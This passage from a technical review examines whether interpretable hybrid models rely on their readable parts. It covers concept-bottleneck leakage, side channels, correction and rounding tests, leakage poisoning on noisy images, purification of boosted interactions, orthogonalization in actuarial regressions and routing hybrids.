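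They add the missing requirement as a penalty. Each unit should take one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent (3 and −3 in their experiments), and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from that value. The model also adds random noise to every unit, which makes tiny differences hard to read. In the earlier joint-training example, the benefit of leaking was thousands of times the penalty for it. The new penalty is at least as large as the amount of extra information, measured in the same units as the error in the answer. If the developer gives it full weight, leaking therefore can't lower the total training loss. A lower weight makes some leakage worthwhile again.

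Galliamov and colleagues use a less selective penalty, which limits all information about the image in the concept layer. This includes the correct concepts, so other terms in the loss have to preserve them. The penalty raised the accuracy of a jointly trained soft model from 70.8% to about 72.7% on the bird photographs, and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on a dataset of everyday objects. On animal photographs, the effect on seven types of model ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3, which does not fit the paper's claim of consistent improvement. Higher accuracy is not evidence of less leakage, because leakage also raises accuracy, but Galliamov and colleagues report separately that leakage fell substantially.

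Moreau and colleagues penalise concept-task leakage during training. They replace the leakage formula with a smooth estimate that gradient descent can reduce, and report a drastic fall in leakage. But a model trained to reduce a leakage score may also learn to leak in ways the score does not measure, such as through a code spread over several concepts. A rounding test would be a better check on such a model than that score.

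### Independent training and hard concepts

Independent training is the simplest remedy. A final predictor trained only on true yes-or-no values cannot learn that 0.73 means "cat". In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, this method also came closest to the designers' intentions. However, it can greatly reduce accuracy. In the bird experiment of Havasi and colleagues, the independently trained soft model was about 10 points less accurate than the best jointly trained one.

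Hard concepts reduce accuracy less in some comparisons. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* found that the hard version of the standard model was less accurate than the soft version by 0.3 points on birds and 1.3 points on a task with 100 classes of photographs. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) also found that soft concepts leak more than hard ones, but that hard models are difficult to train and often lose accuracy.

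Even with rounding, a model could still leak information, for example by scoring a cat's tail as absent to signal that the animal is a cat. But training would penalize that error far more than a shift of 0.01, and a person could notice and correct it.

Some of the accuracy lost by rounding has a cause other than the removal of leakage. Most concept models predict each concept separately, so they can give some probability to combinations that never occur, such as an animal with both fur and scales. A predictor can learn to allow for this if it receives soft scores, but not if it receives hard values. Havasi and colleagues solved the problem by predicting each concept from the image and all the earlier concepts, and their hard model reached 81.7% on the birds. On the hospital data, this made each pass through the training data take more than six times as long. The model in the latent class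 paper instead learns typical combinations of concepts. With hard concepts, it got 72.4% of the birds right, compared with 67.5% for the soft standard model, so a developer may be able to gain more accuracy by modelling how concepts occur together than by tolerating leakage.

Small differences in concept probabilities can still affect the answers of these hard models. The models don't use a single set of yes-or-no values, but average the answer over many sets drawn at random according to the concept probabilities. Suppose the final predictor answers "cat" for fur without a tail, "dog" for a tail without fur, and gives both equal probability otherwise. With probabilities of 0.73 for fur and 0.71 for tail, the averaged probability of "cat" is 0.51, so the difference of 0.02 decides the answer.

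Training puts little pressure on the models of Havasi and colleagues to learn such a rule, because their final predictor trains on true concepts. The latent class model trains partly on its own averaged predictions, which somewhat encourages leakage, although another term in its loss trains the final predictor on true concepts. The paper reports no leakage, based on a test with shuffled concepts. Such a test works on the same principle as the one with fours and fives. If the concept labels a model learns from are unrelated to the answer, any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the concepts.

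### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defends side channels when the list of concepts is incomplete, and makes the same case for leakage in general. An incomplete list cannot fully explain the right answer, so a model without leakage gives at best the same partial explanation as a leaky one, with worse predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

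Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable rarely say how to measure interpretability, which makes their claim impossible to refute. Espinosa Zarlenga instead proposes two conditions for benign leakage. The extra information must cover what the concepts leave out about the answer, and each concept's own information must stay in a separate part of the representation, so that correcting the concept changes only that part.

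Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts, plus 500 unnamed units, and added the loss term for corrected concepts that Marcou and colleagues also use. Its species accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra units. Both models detected the concepts about equally well.

The two models also seemed to use the concepts in the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the strict model. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who consider the strict model interpretable wouldn't say the same of this one.

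One answer is that the five largest weights reveal little about the other 517 units. Many small contributions can add up to a large one, and the difference in accuracy suggests that they did. If 47.6% is close to the best accuracy possible with the 22 predicted concepts, the unnamed units determined at least a quarter of the model's answers. A person who read the five largest weights would learn roughly what the concepts contribute, but not why the model chose one species over another with similar concepts.

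The experiment also tests a different kind of hidden information from the one in the cat and dog example. The 500 units are a side channel, which Espinosa Zarlenga counts as leakage. Anyone who inspects the model can see these units and measure their effect by switching them off, but can't tell from a score of 0.73 that it also means "cat". The first condition for benign leakage could hold in both cases, but the second is much easier to satisfy when the extra information has its own units. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the second condition is hard to enforce directly in models that don't separate the extra information from the concept scores, and instead expects training with corrected concepts to encourage it.

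Another experiment suggests that responding well to corrections is too weak a standard, because a largely opaque network can meet it. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, assigned 22 of its internal units to the concepts, and trained it to give the right answer when those units were set to the true concept values. The network was never trained to predict the concepts, and most of its information bypassed the 22 units, but it still learned to respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga presents this as a sign of how well the method localises concepts, and the units did become fairly good indicators of them.

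### When leaked information misleads

Whether leakage matters depends on what the user does with the concepts. A birdwatcher who wants a species name and treats the concepts as a rough indication of what the model detected gains accuracy from leakage and loses nothing. The same is true for someone who sorts photographs with a concept model and checks the results against known labels, at least while new photographs resemble the old ones.

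Leakage is a bigger problem for a researcher who uses the model to learn about the world. In the task with three hidden numbers, the true rule treated all three concepts alike, but the trained models' weights made one look more important than it was. With medical data, a researcher could similarly conclude that a symptom matters for a diagnosis when the model is using something else in the scan. Leakage also misleads someone who corrects a concept, because overwriting the score deletes any other information it contained.

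The most serious case is when a person approves a decision because the reasons look sound. For example, a radiologist might see "bone spurs: present" and "joint space: narrowed" and accept a severe grade that seems to follow from them. If the grade depends on the second decimal place of the scores, the radiologist has checked the wrong thing. Two patients with the same displayed findings could get different grades, and the radiologist couldn't tell why from the screen.

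The rounding test can identify such cases. The tester rounds every concept score to the precision that the user sees and counts how many decisions change. The displayed concepts cannot explain the decisions that change. The other decisions do not depend on the hidden digits, whatever the leakage score. To check whether the leakage matters for safety, the tester would count the changes among dangerous cases alone, as with the removal of a side channel. The tester would also have to check that the model uses its concepts to decide, because rounding the scores has no effect on a model that ignores them.

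## Experiments with human corrections and changed data

A removal test switches off the opaque part of a model and counts the decisions that change. In a correction test, a person replaces a wrong concept value in the transparent part with the right one, and the tester checks whether the decision changes to match. If it doesn't, something other than that concept determined the decision.

Correcting a model's concept scores by hand is the existing test for concept models that comes closest to testing for safety-relevant computation, because it resembles a situation where a person could prevent harm. Suppose a model recommends treatment when its total score is above zero, and "bone spur" has a weight of 3. A radiologist sees an obvious spur that the model has scored at only 0.2. Correcting the score to 1 adds 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the total. If the total was −1, it rises to 1.4 and the model now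 recommends treatment. But if a side channel had lowered the total to −4, the correction raises it only to −1.6, and the model still doesn't recommend treatment.

If correcting the spur doesn't change the decision, that alone proves little, since the other concepts may have rightly outweighed it. Testers therefore correct more and more concepts until all have their true values. Any remaining mistakes come from the side channel, the final predictor, or a list of concepts too short to determine the answer.

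### Reading a correction curve

Most such experiments simulate the human corrections. The experimenter corrects randomly chosen concepts, or groups of related concepts, using the true values from the dataset's labels, and plots accuracy against the number corrected. If scores run from 0 to 1, a correction sets each one to 0 or 1. For scores without limits, Koh and colleagues suggested using the 5th or 95th percentile of the values in the training data.

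*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) plots such curves for the bird photographs with 112 concepts. A standard concept model, trained jointly and with no side channel, identified 71.0% of the birds without corrections. Correcting a fifth of the concept groups raised this to 80.4%, correcting two fifths raised it to 90.4%, and correcting all of them raised it to 98.0%. The true concepts are enough to identify the species, so the remaining 2% are mistakes by the final predictor. The 27-point gain shows that most of the original mistakes came from wrong concept scores and that the final predictor uses the corrected scores.

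The steepness of a curve depends on what counts as one correction. Kalampalikis and colleagues sorted the bird concepts into 27 groups of mutually exclusive options, such as possible tail colours. Correcting about 20 groups helped as much as correcting almost 90 single concepts.

Correcting concepts can also lower a model's accuracy. On the clothing images with incomplete concepts, Kalampalikis and colleagues found that a standard concept model's accuracy started at 91% and fell towards 60% as they corrected it. The corrections were right, but they removed leaked information, leaving the model only as accurate as the true concepts allowed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw a similar decline in jointly trained models with unbounded concept scores when the list of concepts was short. A correction test can therefore also reveal leakage, although users would see the model get worse as they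 made more corrections.

### Corrections in models with a side channel

In CREAM, the model of Kalampalikis and colleagues, a correction updates only the concept route, and the side channel keeps the value it computed from the image. If that value reflects the same error that produced the wrong concept, it still pushes the prediction toward the old answer.

How much corrections help depends on how the developer trained the model. Kalampalikis and colleagues used the clothing images with complete concepts to compare versions of CREAM trained with the side channel off for different shares of the time. Corrections raised accuracy in all versions, but more steeply in those that gave the concepts more importance. In smile recognition, correcting all seven attributes raised CREAM's accuracy from about 81% to 84.5%, the same as a classifier that received only the true attributes.

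On the bird and face data, models without a side channel lost some accuracy after many corrections, and adding one seemed to reduce the loss. Corrections don't change the side channel's signal, so it can keep the answer stable when the corrected scores are unlike those in training, but it would also keep a wrong answer in place if the signal were wrong.

Debot and Marra tested whether their penalty on side-channel use makes models respond more to concept corrections. For each design, they took the version that was most accurate without the penalty, retrained it with penalties of different strengths, and corrected concepts in a random order. Models trained with the penalty gained more from corrections. Debot and Marra regard this as an automatic benefit, since a model that uses its side channel less has to use its concepts more. Because the concept scores were already rounded, a correction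 changed a score only where the model had been wrong, so the improvement can't come from replacing uncertain scores with confident ones.

A model can respond well to corrections and still depend heavily on its side channel. For example, correcting the incomplete clothing concepts did not lower CREAM's accuracy, even though its side channel determined about a third of its answers. Debot and Marra point out that a model's response to corrections also depends on its design and on whether the corrected values resemble those it saw in training.

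Corrections can also reveal that a model does not use the connections its developer drew. In CREAM's diagram for clothing, "clothes" affects the answer only through narrower concepts such as "tops". Kalampalikis and colleagues built a version in which correcting a broad concept also updates the narrower ones, and found that this hardly changed accuracy. They attribute this to technical problems with the update, but also suggest that each narrow concept relies mainly on its own signal from the image and very little on the broad concept. There was also little to correct, since CREAM usually gets 98% or 99% of the individual clothing concepts right, but "clothes" still apparently mattered less than a reader would expect from the diagram.

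### Unusual images

A person's help is most valuable when images differ from the model's training data. For example, a radiologist can often read a grainy scan that a network gets wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues simulated such images by changing as many as 10% of the colour values in each test photograph to their minimum or maximum, which covers the picture in specks. They then corrected the concepts as before.

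The table compares the standard concept model with Yuksekgonul and colleagues' design, which fits a residual after the concept model is trained and adds it to that model's output. The figures are the percentage of birds each model identified correctly.

| Concept groups corrected | Standard model, clean | Standard model, noisy | Model with residual, clean | Model with residual, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
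| None | 71.0 | 14.4 | 71.8 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 38.3 | 76.3 | 9.8 |
| 40% | 90.4 | 77.6 | 80.6 | 18.7 |
| 60% | 95.4 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 28.6 |
| 80% | 97.3 | 96.6 | 86.3 | 40.6 |
| All | 98.0 | 98.0 | 88.1 | 50.3 |

Before any corrections, noise severely reduced both models' accuracy. Correcting every concept score fully restored the standard model's accuracy, because nothing from the noisy image then reached the final predictor. The other model's residual still came from the noisy image, so even with every concept corrected, the model predicted the wrong species for half of the photographs.

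With all concepts corrected, the same design without its residual got 83.5% of the clean photographs and 83.8% of the noisy ones right. The residual therefore raised accuracy by about 5 points on clean photographs and lowered it by about 34 on noisy ones. The noisy results varied by 7 to 10 points between training runs, which is too little to explain the 34-point drop. If the concept parts of the two models were equally good, switching off the residual after the corrections would have prevented about two thirds of the mistakes on noisy photographs.

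The residual was compensating for a concept part that made poorer use of the true values. The standard model reached 98% from the same list of concepts, so the residual was not supplying facts that the concepts lacked, and a better concept part could have made it unnecessary for this purpose.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning. Extra information that helps on familiar images becomes misleading on unusual ones, and correcting the concepts does not remove it. They also found this effect in concept embedding models. When they plotted the signals in one such model's concept layer, clean and noisy photographs formed separate clusters, which remained separate after they corrected every concept.

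They propose a minimum standard for corrections, which should hold for any kind of test data:

accuracy after correcting a set of concepts ≥ accuracy of the best classifier that sees only those true values

The model with a residual falls far short of this on noisy birds, where the right-hand side is close to 100% once all concepts are correct. Its curve on clean photographs showed little sign of this shortfall. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had chosen each model's settings by how well it responded to corrections on validation data, so a good response on familiar images evidently did not carry over to noisy ones.

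### A gate for the extra information

Neither Debot and Marra nor Kalampalikis and colleagues tested their models on altered images. Reducing a model's reliance on its side channel should limit the damage from such changes, and a user of CREAM can switch the channel off entirely. Kalampalikis and colleagues suggest that future models could do this automatically when their concept predictions are uncertain.

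MixCEM, the model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, works on this principle. For each concept, it learns two fixed lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". It adds extra information from the image to each list, but scales it down when the concept prediction is uncertain:

list used = fixed list + (1 − H(p)) × extra information

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) is its entropy in bits. When p is 0.99, 92% of the extra information gets through, compared with 53% at 0.9, 12% at 0.7 and none at 0.5. The model then blends the two lists in proportion to p. A correction sets p to 1 or 0 for this blending step only. If it also changed the p used for scaling, the entropy would drop to zero and all the extra information from a noisy image would get through.

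The training loss includes a term for the model's error when it has only the fixed lists and the true concepts. In a smaller version of the bird task, giving this term too little weight weakened the model's response to corrections on both clean and noisy photographs. Training also randomly drops the extra information, which made little difference on the birds but helped on the faces.

On noisy photographs of animals, with only a tenth of the concepts available, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to 48 points higher than that of a concept embedding model and up to 41 points higher than that of one designed to respond to corrections.

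The gate's effect is clearer in a face classification task with 256 classes and six concepts, which were not enough to determine the class. With all six concepts corrected, MixCEM classified 69.2% of the clean photographs correctly and 62.5% of the noisy ones. A probabilistic concept model, which uses the same representation of a concept for every image, got 63.0% in both cases. MixCEM's extra information therefore added about 6 points on clean photographs and nothing on noisy ones, so the gate seems to have prevented harm from the noise without preserving any of the benefit.

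The gate helps much less when the user makes no corrections. With a quarter of the bird concepts and only 5% noise, MixCEM got 29.7% right and the concept embedding model 24.1%, although both reach about 74% on clean photographs. MixCEM also fell below the minimum standard on a set of everyday photographs and, briefly, on the faces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to unreliable concept labels. They also acknowledge that an image may be too damaged for an expert to correct the concept, and that the extra information may then still cause errors.

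### Changes other than noise

MixCEM kept its advantage when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blurred, rotated or shrank the photographs. When they reduced images to a quarter of their size and corrected all concepts, MixCEM was up to 20 points more accurate than the two embedding models. In another experiment, models learned to judge the sum of 11 handwritten digits, with the identities of five as concepts, and were then tested on digits from photographs of house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's score for ranking cases was about 31 points above the concept embedding model's but only 3 above the probabilistic model's. The larger gap arose partly because the concept embedding model was hard to train on this task.

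Changed backgrounds are a harder case. One version of the bird data pairs each species with a particular background during training and breaks the pairing in the test. With the full list of concepts and no corrections, MixCEM did worse on this test than the standard and probabilistic models. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think those models did better because their fixed representation of each concept keeps out information about the background. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model with an ordinary side channel also did better than MixCEM.

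The gate may be part of the problem, because it responds to uncertainty in the concept predictions. Specks make a bird's features hard to recognise, so the predictions become uncertain and the gate closes. A bird in front of the wrong background is still easy to see, and the model may predict its concepts confidently while the extra information describes the background. An entropy gate can't detect that. It also can't detect concepts that the model gets wrong with high confidence, which are the mistakes a person most needs to be able to correct.

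MixCEM did better when the list of concepts was short. In that setting, it was the most accurate model on the changed backgrounds, and it beat the embedding model designed for corrections by more than 10 points when all concepts were corrected.

### Corrections by real people

All three teams took their corrections from the dataset's labels, so their simulated expert never made a mistake. If a real person had a 95% chance of getting each of the 27 groups of bird concepts right, with independent errors, they would get all 27 right for only 25% of the birds, and few users would reach the right-hand end of the curve.

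The bird labels also contain information that a user might not have. A majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same values, so correcting the belly colour gives the model the species' usual belly colour, even if the photograph shows the bird from behind. Part of the rise to 98% therefore comes from information that nobody could have read off the image.

The random order has the opposite effect, because a careful user would start with the concepts that matter most or look most obviously wrong, and earlier research found that choosing corrections well improves accuracy considerably. Curves from real users might therefore rise faster at first and level off lower. An experiment with clinicians could measure both effects, but it would have to record which concepts they chose to correct, how often their corrections were right, and whether they noticed when the decision failed to change.

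A test for safety-relevant computation would begin with dangerous cases that the model had missed because of a wrong concept. A clinician would correct only what they could see in the scan, and the experimenter would count how many decisions changed to the safe one, first with the side channel on and then with it off. Repeating this with degraded scans would show whether poisoning affects the cases where it could do the most harm. The datasets in these three papers can't support such a test because they consist of birds and other animals, clothes, faces, everyday objects and digits, and an error such as confusing two sparrow species harms no one.

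## Experiments on models that fit another model's errors

Takeover is much easier to test with tabular data, such as insurance records or survey answers, than in image models, because a researcher can fit a readable formula on its own in seconds and compare it with the same formula inside a hybrid. Many hybrids for tabular data use boosting, which builds a prediction from a series of models, each trained on the errors that the earlier ones leave.

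Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, fit the opaque part of their hybrid with the standard procedure. In each round, they compute the current error on every training case, fit a small decision tree to those errors, and add a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction. If the loss is not squared error, the tree fits the negative gradient, the direction in which a small change to the prediction lowers the loss fastest. For a yes-or-no outcome predicted in log-odds, this equals the outcome minus the predicted probability, as with the target of 0.7 in Kanziga and colleagues' scorecard.

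Suppose an insurer records yearly claims per 100 drivers in four groups of equal size. The starting prediction is the overall average, 5. Each tree can split the drivers only once, and the insurer adds half of the tree's output to the prediction.

| Drivers | Claims | Error at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, country | 2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
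| Older, city | 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Young, country | 4 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Young, city | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In round 1, the tree splits the drivers by age. The average error is −2 for older drivers and 2 for young ones, so adding half the average error changes the predictions to 4 for older drivers and 6 for young ones. In round 2, the best split is by area, with average errors of −2 in the country and 2 in the city. The predictions become 3, 5, 5 and 7, and with more rounds they approach 1, 5, 5 and 9.

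The errors in the last column average zero for each age and each area, so no further one-question tree can reduce them, but a two-question tree or a neural network could. The remaining errors come from an interaction between age and area, since youth adds 2 claims in the country but 6 in the city.

### Interactions, noise and rare groups

The same column of errors could be noise. The interaction is measured by the contrast 2 − 4 − 4 + 10 = 4. With only 100 drivers in each group, chance alone would make this contrast vary by about 4.5 claims, so the pattern might be due to chance. With 10,000 drivers in each group, the same rates would give a contrast of 400 claims, and chance would make it vary by about 45. A flexible second stage fits the pattern in both cases, so we can only tell whether it is real by checking it on new data.

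A second stage can also correct the predictions for a rare group, but training tends to correct larger groups first. Correcting a group of n cases with an average error of e lowers the sum of squared errors by n·e². The reduction is 1,000 for a group of 1,000 with an average error of 1, but only 360 for a group of 10 with an average error of 6. Wang and colleagues also penalise the square of each correction a tree makes, as many boosting programs do, and this shrinks the corrections for small groups more. If the penalty counts as much as ten cases, a group of ten gets half the correction it needs in a given round, and a group of 1,000 gets 99%.

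So the first model's errors are a mixture, and we can't tell from a good second-stage score what the mixture contains. Researchers have developed ways to separate its components when both stages are simple enough.

### Dividing a function between single features and pairs

Explainable boosting machines are a readable form of boosting because a person can plot every piece. They first fit a curve for each feature, then fit tables for selected pairs of features to the remaining errors. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) examined whether fitting in this order keeps single-feature effects out of the pair tables in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*.

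The difficulty is that the same predictions can be divided in several ways. One model of the insurer's data could start from 2 claims, add 2 for young drivers and 2 for city drivers, and add another 4 for young city drivers. A second could start from 10, subtract 6 for older drivers and 6 for country drivers, and add 4 for older country drivers. Both give exactly the right figures, but a reader would conclude from the first that young city drivers are the special case, and from the second that older country drivers are.

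Lengerich and colleagues remove this ambiguity by moving everything that a single feature can express out of the interaction. They call the method purification. In the first model, the interaction table starts like this:

| | Country | City |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0 | 0 |
| Young | 0 | 4 |

The row for young drivers averages 2, so the method subtracts 2 from both of its entries and adds 2 to the effect of youth. The columns now average −1 and 1, and the method moves these amounts to the effects of country and city. What remains is the pure interaction:

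| | Country | City |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 | −1 |
| Young | −1 | 1 |

Every row and column of the table now averages zero. After the method also moves the averages of the single-feature effects into the starting value, the model starts from 5 and adds or subtracts 2 for age and 2 for area. The second model ends up in exactly the same form. The purified table also matches the errors that one-question trees left after many rounds.

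Purification never changes a prediction, and it works for any model whose output changes in steps, including boosted trees. The purified effects depend on who is in the data. If 90% of drivers of each age lived in the city, the purified effect of youth would be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.6 claims instead of 4. A readable effect is therefore an average over a particular population, so it can differ between populations even when the model is the same.

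Lengerich and colleagues trained models on hospital records to predict whether patients in intensive care would die. For explainable boosting machines, purification hardly changed the curve for age but considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement involved in many interactions. Fitting single features first had reduced takeover but not eliminated it, possibly because the first fit was incomplete.

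The problem was worse in ordinary boosted trees with two questions, which learn single features and pairs together rather than in sequence. Purification changed their curves much more. In a model of California house prices, the unpurified table for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Another model imitated COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending and guides bail decisions in the United States. Before purification, many of the imitating model's single-feature effects had the opposite sign to those in other additive models. Purification made the effects much more consistent across models. An auditor who read only the unpurified effects could have reached the wrong conclusion about which facts raised a defendant's score.

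The interactions probably contained some noise. Purified curves were often more jagged than the originals, and since purification only moves effects between terms, the jaggedness must have come from the interactions. Lengerich and colleagues suspect that boosted trees estimate interactions unreliably and that penalizing interactions more strongly could improve accuracy.

Opaque models can also miss real interactions. Lengerich and colleagues reinterpreted an earlier test of random forests, which average many decision trees, on simulated genetic data. After purification, all the designs that contained an interaction had an equally strong one, but the results suggest that the forests found it more easily when the genes also had strong separate effects. A developer would hope that a second stage could find factors that matter only in combination, but these may be the hardest for it to find.

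### Networks on top of insurance regressions

Insurers usually estimate claims with a regression in which the effects multiply. A combined actuarial neural network, which *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) describes, adds a network's adjustment to the regression's prediction. For claim counts, *Optimization of Actuarial Neural Networks with Response Surface Methodology* (2024) does the addition on a logarithmic scale:

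log(expected claims) = regression + network

A network output of 0.1 therefore raises the expected number of claims by about 10.5%.

The choice of scale affects how much is left for the network. A standard claim-count regression with separate effects for age and area would predict 1.8, 4.2, 4.2 and 9.8 claims for the four groups of drivers. Its largest error is 0.2, compared with 1 for every group in the additive model. The regression multiplies the two effects, which accounts for most of the extra claims among young city drivers. Lengerich and colleagues make the same point with a product of two quantities, whose interaction disappears when one takes the logarithm. Before concluding that an interaction needs an opaque module, a developer should check whether a different scale would remove that need.

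In one use of these networks, the opaque part is a temporary tool. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) freezes an insurer's existing regression and trains a network to improve on its predictions. The network is then used to find pairs of variables whose interactions are missing from the regression, so that the insurer can add them. The paper notes that insurers cannot yet use the combined model in production, partly because it is hard to interpret.

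A network can also add information that the regression never had. In *Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data* (2023), the regression receives the traditional variables, and the network receives those plus data recorded while the customer drives. Any improvement could come from the driving data or from interactions among the traditional variables, and the network could also take over effects that the regression can express. Training a second network without the driving data would help separate these contributions. The source of the improvement matters to the customer because an insurer can explain a missing interaction by adding it to the formula, but cannot do so for a driving pattern that only the network detects.

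### Keeping readable effects out of the network

Rügamer and colleagues developed a method called orthogonalization to stop a network from absorbing effects that the readable formula can express. During training, it subtracts the part of the network's output that the formula could reproduce. If the network produces 1.5x plus a U-shaped curve, only the curve remains, so the formula has to learn the 1.5x term.

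The toy example in *deepregression*, with a true slope of 2, shows this effect in an actual training run. The formula's slope was 2.00 with orthogonalization and 0.91 without it, so the unrestricted network had taken over more than half of the input's contribution. But the software detects overlapping inputs by name. When the network received a copy of the input under a different name, the protection failed and the slope fell to 1.74. Explicitly naming the copy as something to remove brought the slope back to 2.05. Real data often contain near-copies, such as two measures of income, which a developer could easily overlook.

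*Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) tested the method on 20 simulated datasets for each of several kinds of outcome. Each of ten features had a linear effect and a curved effect, and the product of all ten was added as an interaction. Although the network received every feature, it did not absorb the linear and curved effects, and the formula recovered their shapes except when the noise was extreme. However, the features ranged from −1 to 1, so their product typically had a size of about 0.004. Where the noise was normally distributed, its size was at least 0.1, so the network had almost nothing useful to learn. The test therefore shows that orthogonalization stops the network from taking over effects that the formula can express, but not that the network can still learn the effects that the formula can't.

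Rügamer later found that it often could not. He compared orthogonalization during training with his later method, which trains the hybrid freely and moves the readable effects back into the formula afterwards. These are the average squared errors with the larger networks:

| Model | Airfoil | Diabetes | Concrete | Forest fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model alone | 119 | 140 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
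| Network alone | 22 | 63 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Hybrid, orthogonalized during training | 113 | 120 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Hybrid, orthogonalized afterwards | 14 | 57 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

On the airfoil data, the readable model could not fit most of the pattern, and restricting the network during training kept the network from fitting it too. Small batches can cause this. If training processes 32 cases at a time and the readable module has 40 adjustable weights, the module can usually reproduce any 32 outputs exactly, so the method subtracts everything the network produces. Correcting the division between the two models after training avoids this problem because it does not change the predictions.

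The forest fire data show the opposite case, in which a network adds nothing that the readable model lacks. Rügamer found something similar in a model of delays on American flights, based on about 120 million records. The interactions in the network hardly affected the predictions, yet the network had absorbed part of the effects of scheduled departure and arrival times. These effects became larger once he moved the absorbed part back into the readable part of the model. A network can therefore take over readable effects even when it adds very little that the readable part cannot express.

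The original method also has trouble when the model is nonlinear, as with the log-odds in a credit score. *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (2024) applied orthogonalization to the related problem of removing a sensitive attribute's influence from predictions. In its comparison, only a version adapted to nonlinear models made predictions uncorrelated with the attribute.

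### A readable part that could have done more

PIE, a hybrid model by Wang and colleagues, has a readable curve for each feature and boosted trees for everything else. Each training round improves the curves and then adds a tree, so both parts learn together from the start. Wang and colleagues measure transparency by dividing the share of variation that the curves explain by the share that the whole model explains.

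They also report how well the curves predict without the trees, and how well a separate additive model, which also uses one curve per feature, predicts when trained alone. Although they present these figures as a comparison of accuracy, together they provide the refitting test that separates takeover from leftover work. The table gives the share of variation explained on new data:

| Data | Curves inside PIE | Additive model alone | Whole PIE model |
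|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | 78% | 78% | 96% |
| Protein structure | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Energy use | 11% | 17% | 55% |
| Blog comments | 24% | 41% | 51% |
| Crime rates | 22% | 91% | 92% |

On the power grid and protein data, the hybrid's curves performed as well as an additive model on its own. The trees were fitting what the curves missed, and since the curves already covered single features, most of that must have come from combinations of features.

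The results on the crime data were very different. A readable model could explain almost as much as the whole hybrid, but the curves inside the hybrid explained only about 22% of that, because the trees had taken over most of the prediction. Wang and colleagues describe the extracted curves as highly competitive with other readable models, which is true on several datasets but not this one. The 22% figure is rough, since the result varied a lot between the five test samples and the dataset had only 2,215 cases for 120 features. A developer who looked only at the hybrid's accuracy would not know that a readable model was nearly as good.

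Wang and colleagues do not investigate the cause. Possible causes include joint training and shrinkage of the curves. The settings came from a search for the most accurate predictions, with no preference for a readable solution. An explainable boosting machine, which fits single features first, got about 94% of its explained variation on the crime data from those features. It was also much less accurate, leaving 27% of the variation unexplained compared with PIE's 8%, so the order of fitting is not the only difference.

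Limiting the length of the formula also moves computation into the trees. Wang and colleagues retrained PIE with at most eight features in the readable part. On the power grid data, the error stayed the same, but the readable part's share of explained variation fell from 82% to 33% because the trees had learned the single-feature effects that the shorter formula could no longer include.

In a survey, 57 students rated a hybrid with an opaque share of 10% almost as easy to understand as a weighted sum of seven features, and easier than a weighted sum of 14. Their ratings were lower when the opaque share was 40%, and some students called the explanation vague and less trustworthy. People may readily accept a small opaque share, even though it can determine the outcome when a decision is near the threshold.

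### Cases left to the black box

In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) built routing hybrids. They started with a trained black box and searched for rules that could replace it on as many cases as possible without losing much accuracy.

One of their models uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its readable part has two rules. Someone gets a "no" if they have no capital gains or losses, limited education and a job outside technical support. They also get a "no" if they are 41 or younger, work fewer than 40 hours a week, have no capital gains and are not married to a civilian spouse. These rules cover 71.6% of people, and the hybrid is 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the black box alone.

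This model is mostly transparent by the usual measure, but both rules can only output "no", so every "yes" comes from the black box. A hospital that used such a model to detect disease could explain many of its negative results but none of its positive ones. Transparency should therefore be reported separately for each answer, as should agreement in a removal test.

Another version replaces the rules with a weighted sum and two thresholds. On the census data, a score of at least 1.98 means "yes", a score of at most 0.70 means "no", and the black box decides everything in between. The readable part handled 39% of people, and the hybrid was 86.1% accurate. This design sends the doubtful cases to the black box, because the readable part handles only cases with clear scores.

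The rules covered more cases in a hybrid that predicts juvenile delinquency from survey answers about violence. Two rules handled 80% of cases, and the hybrid was 90.6% accurate, slightly better than the black box's 90.4%. Accuracy fell quickly when Wang and Lin used rules for more than 80% of cases, and they conclude that the remaining 20% need a more advanced model. However, a weighted sum with 303 terms was 90.9% accurate on the same data. That formula is too long for most people to read, but it handled the difficult cases without an opaque network or a large collection of trees.

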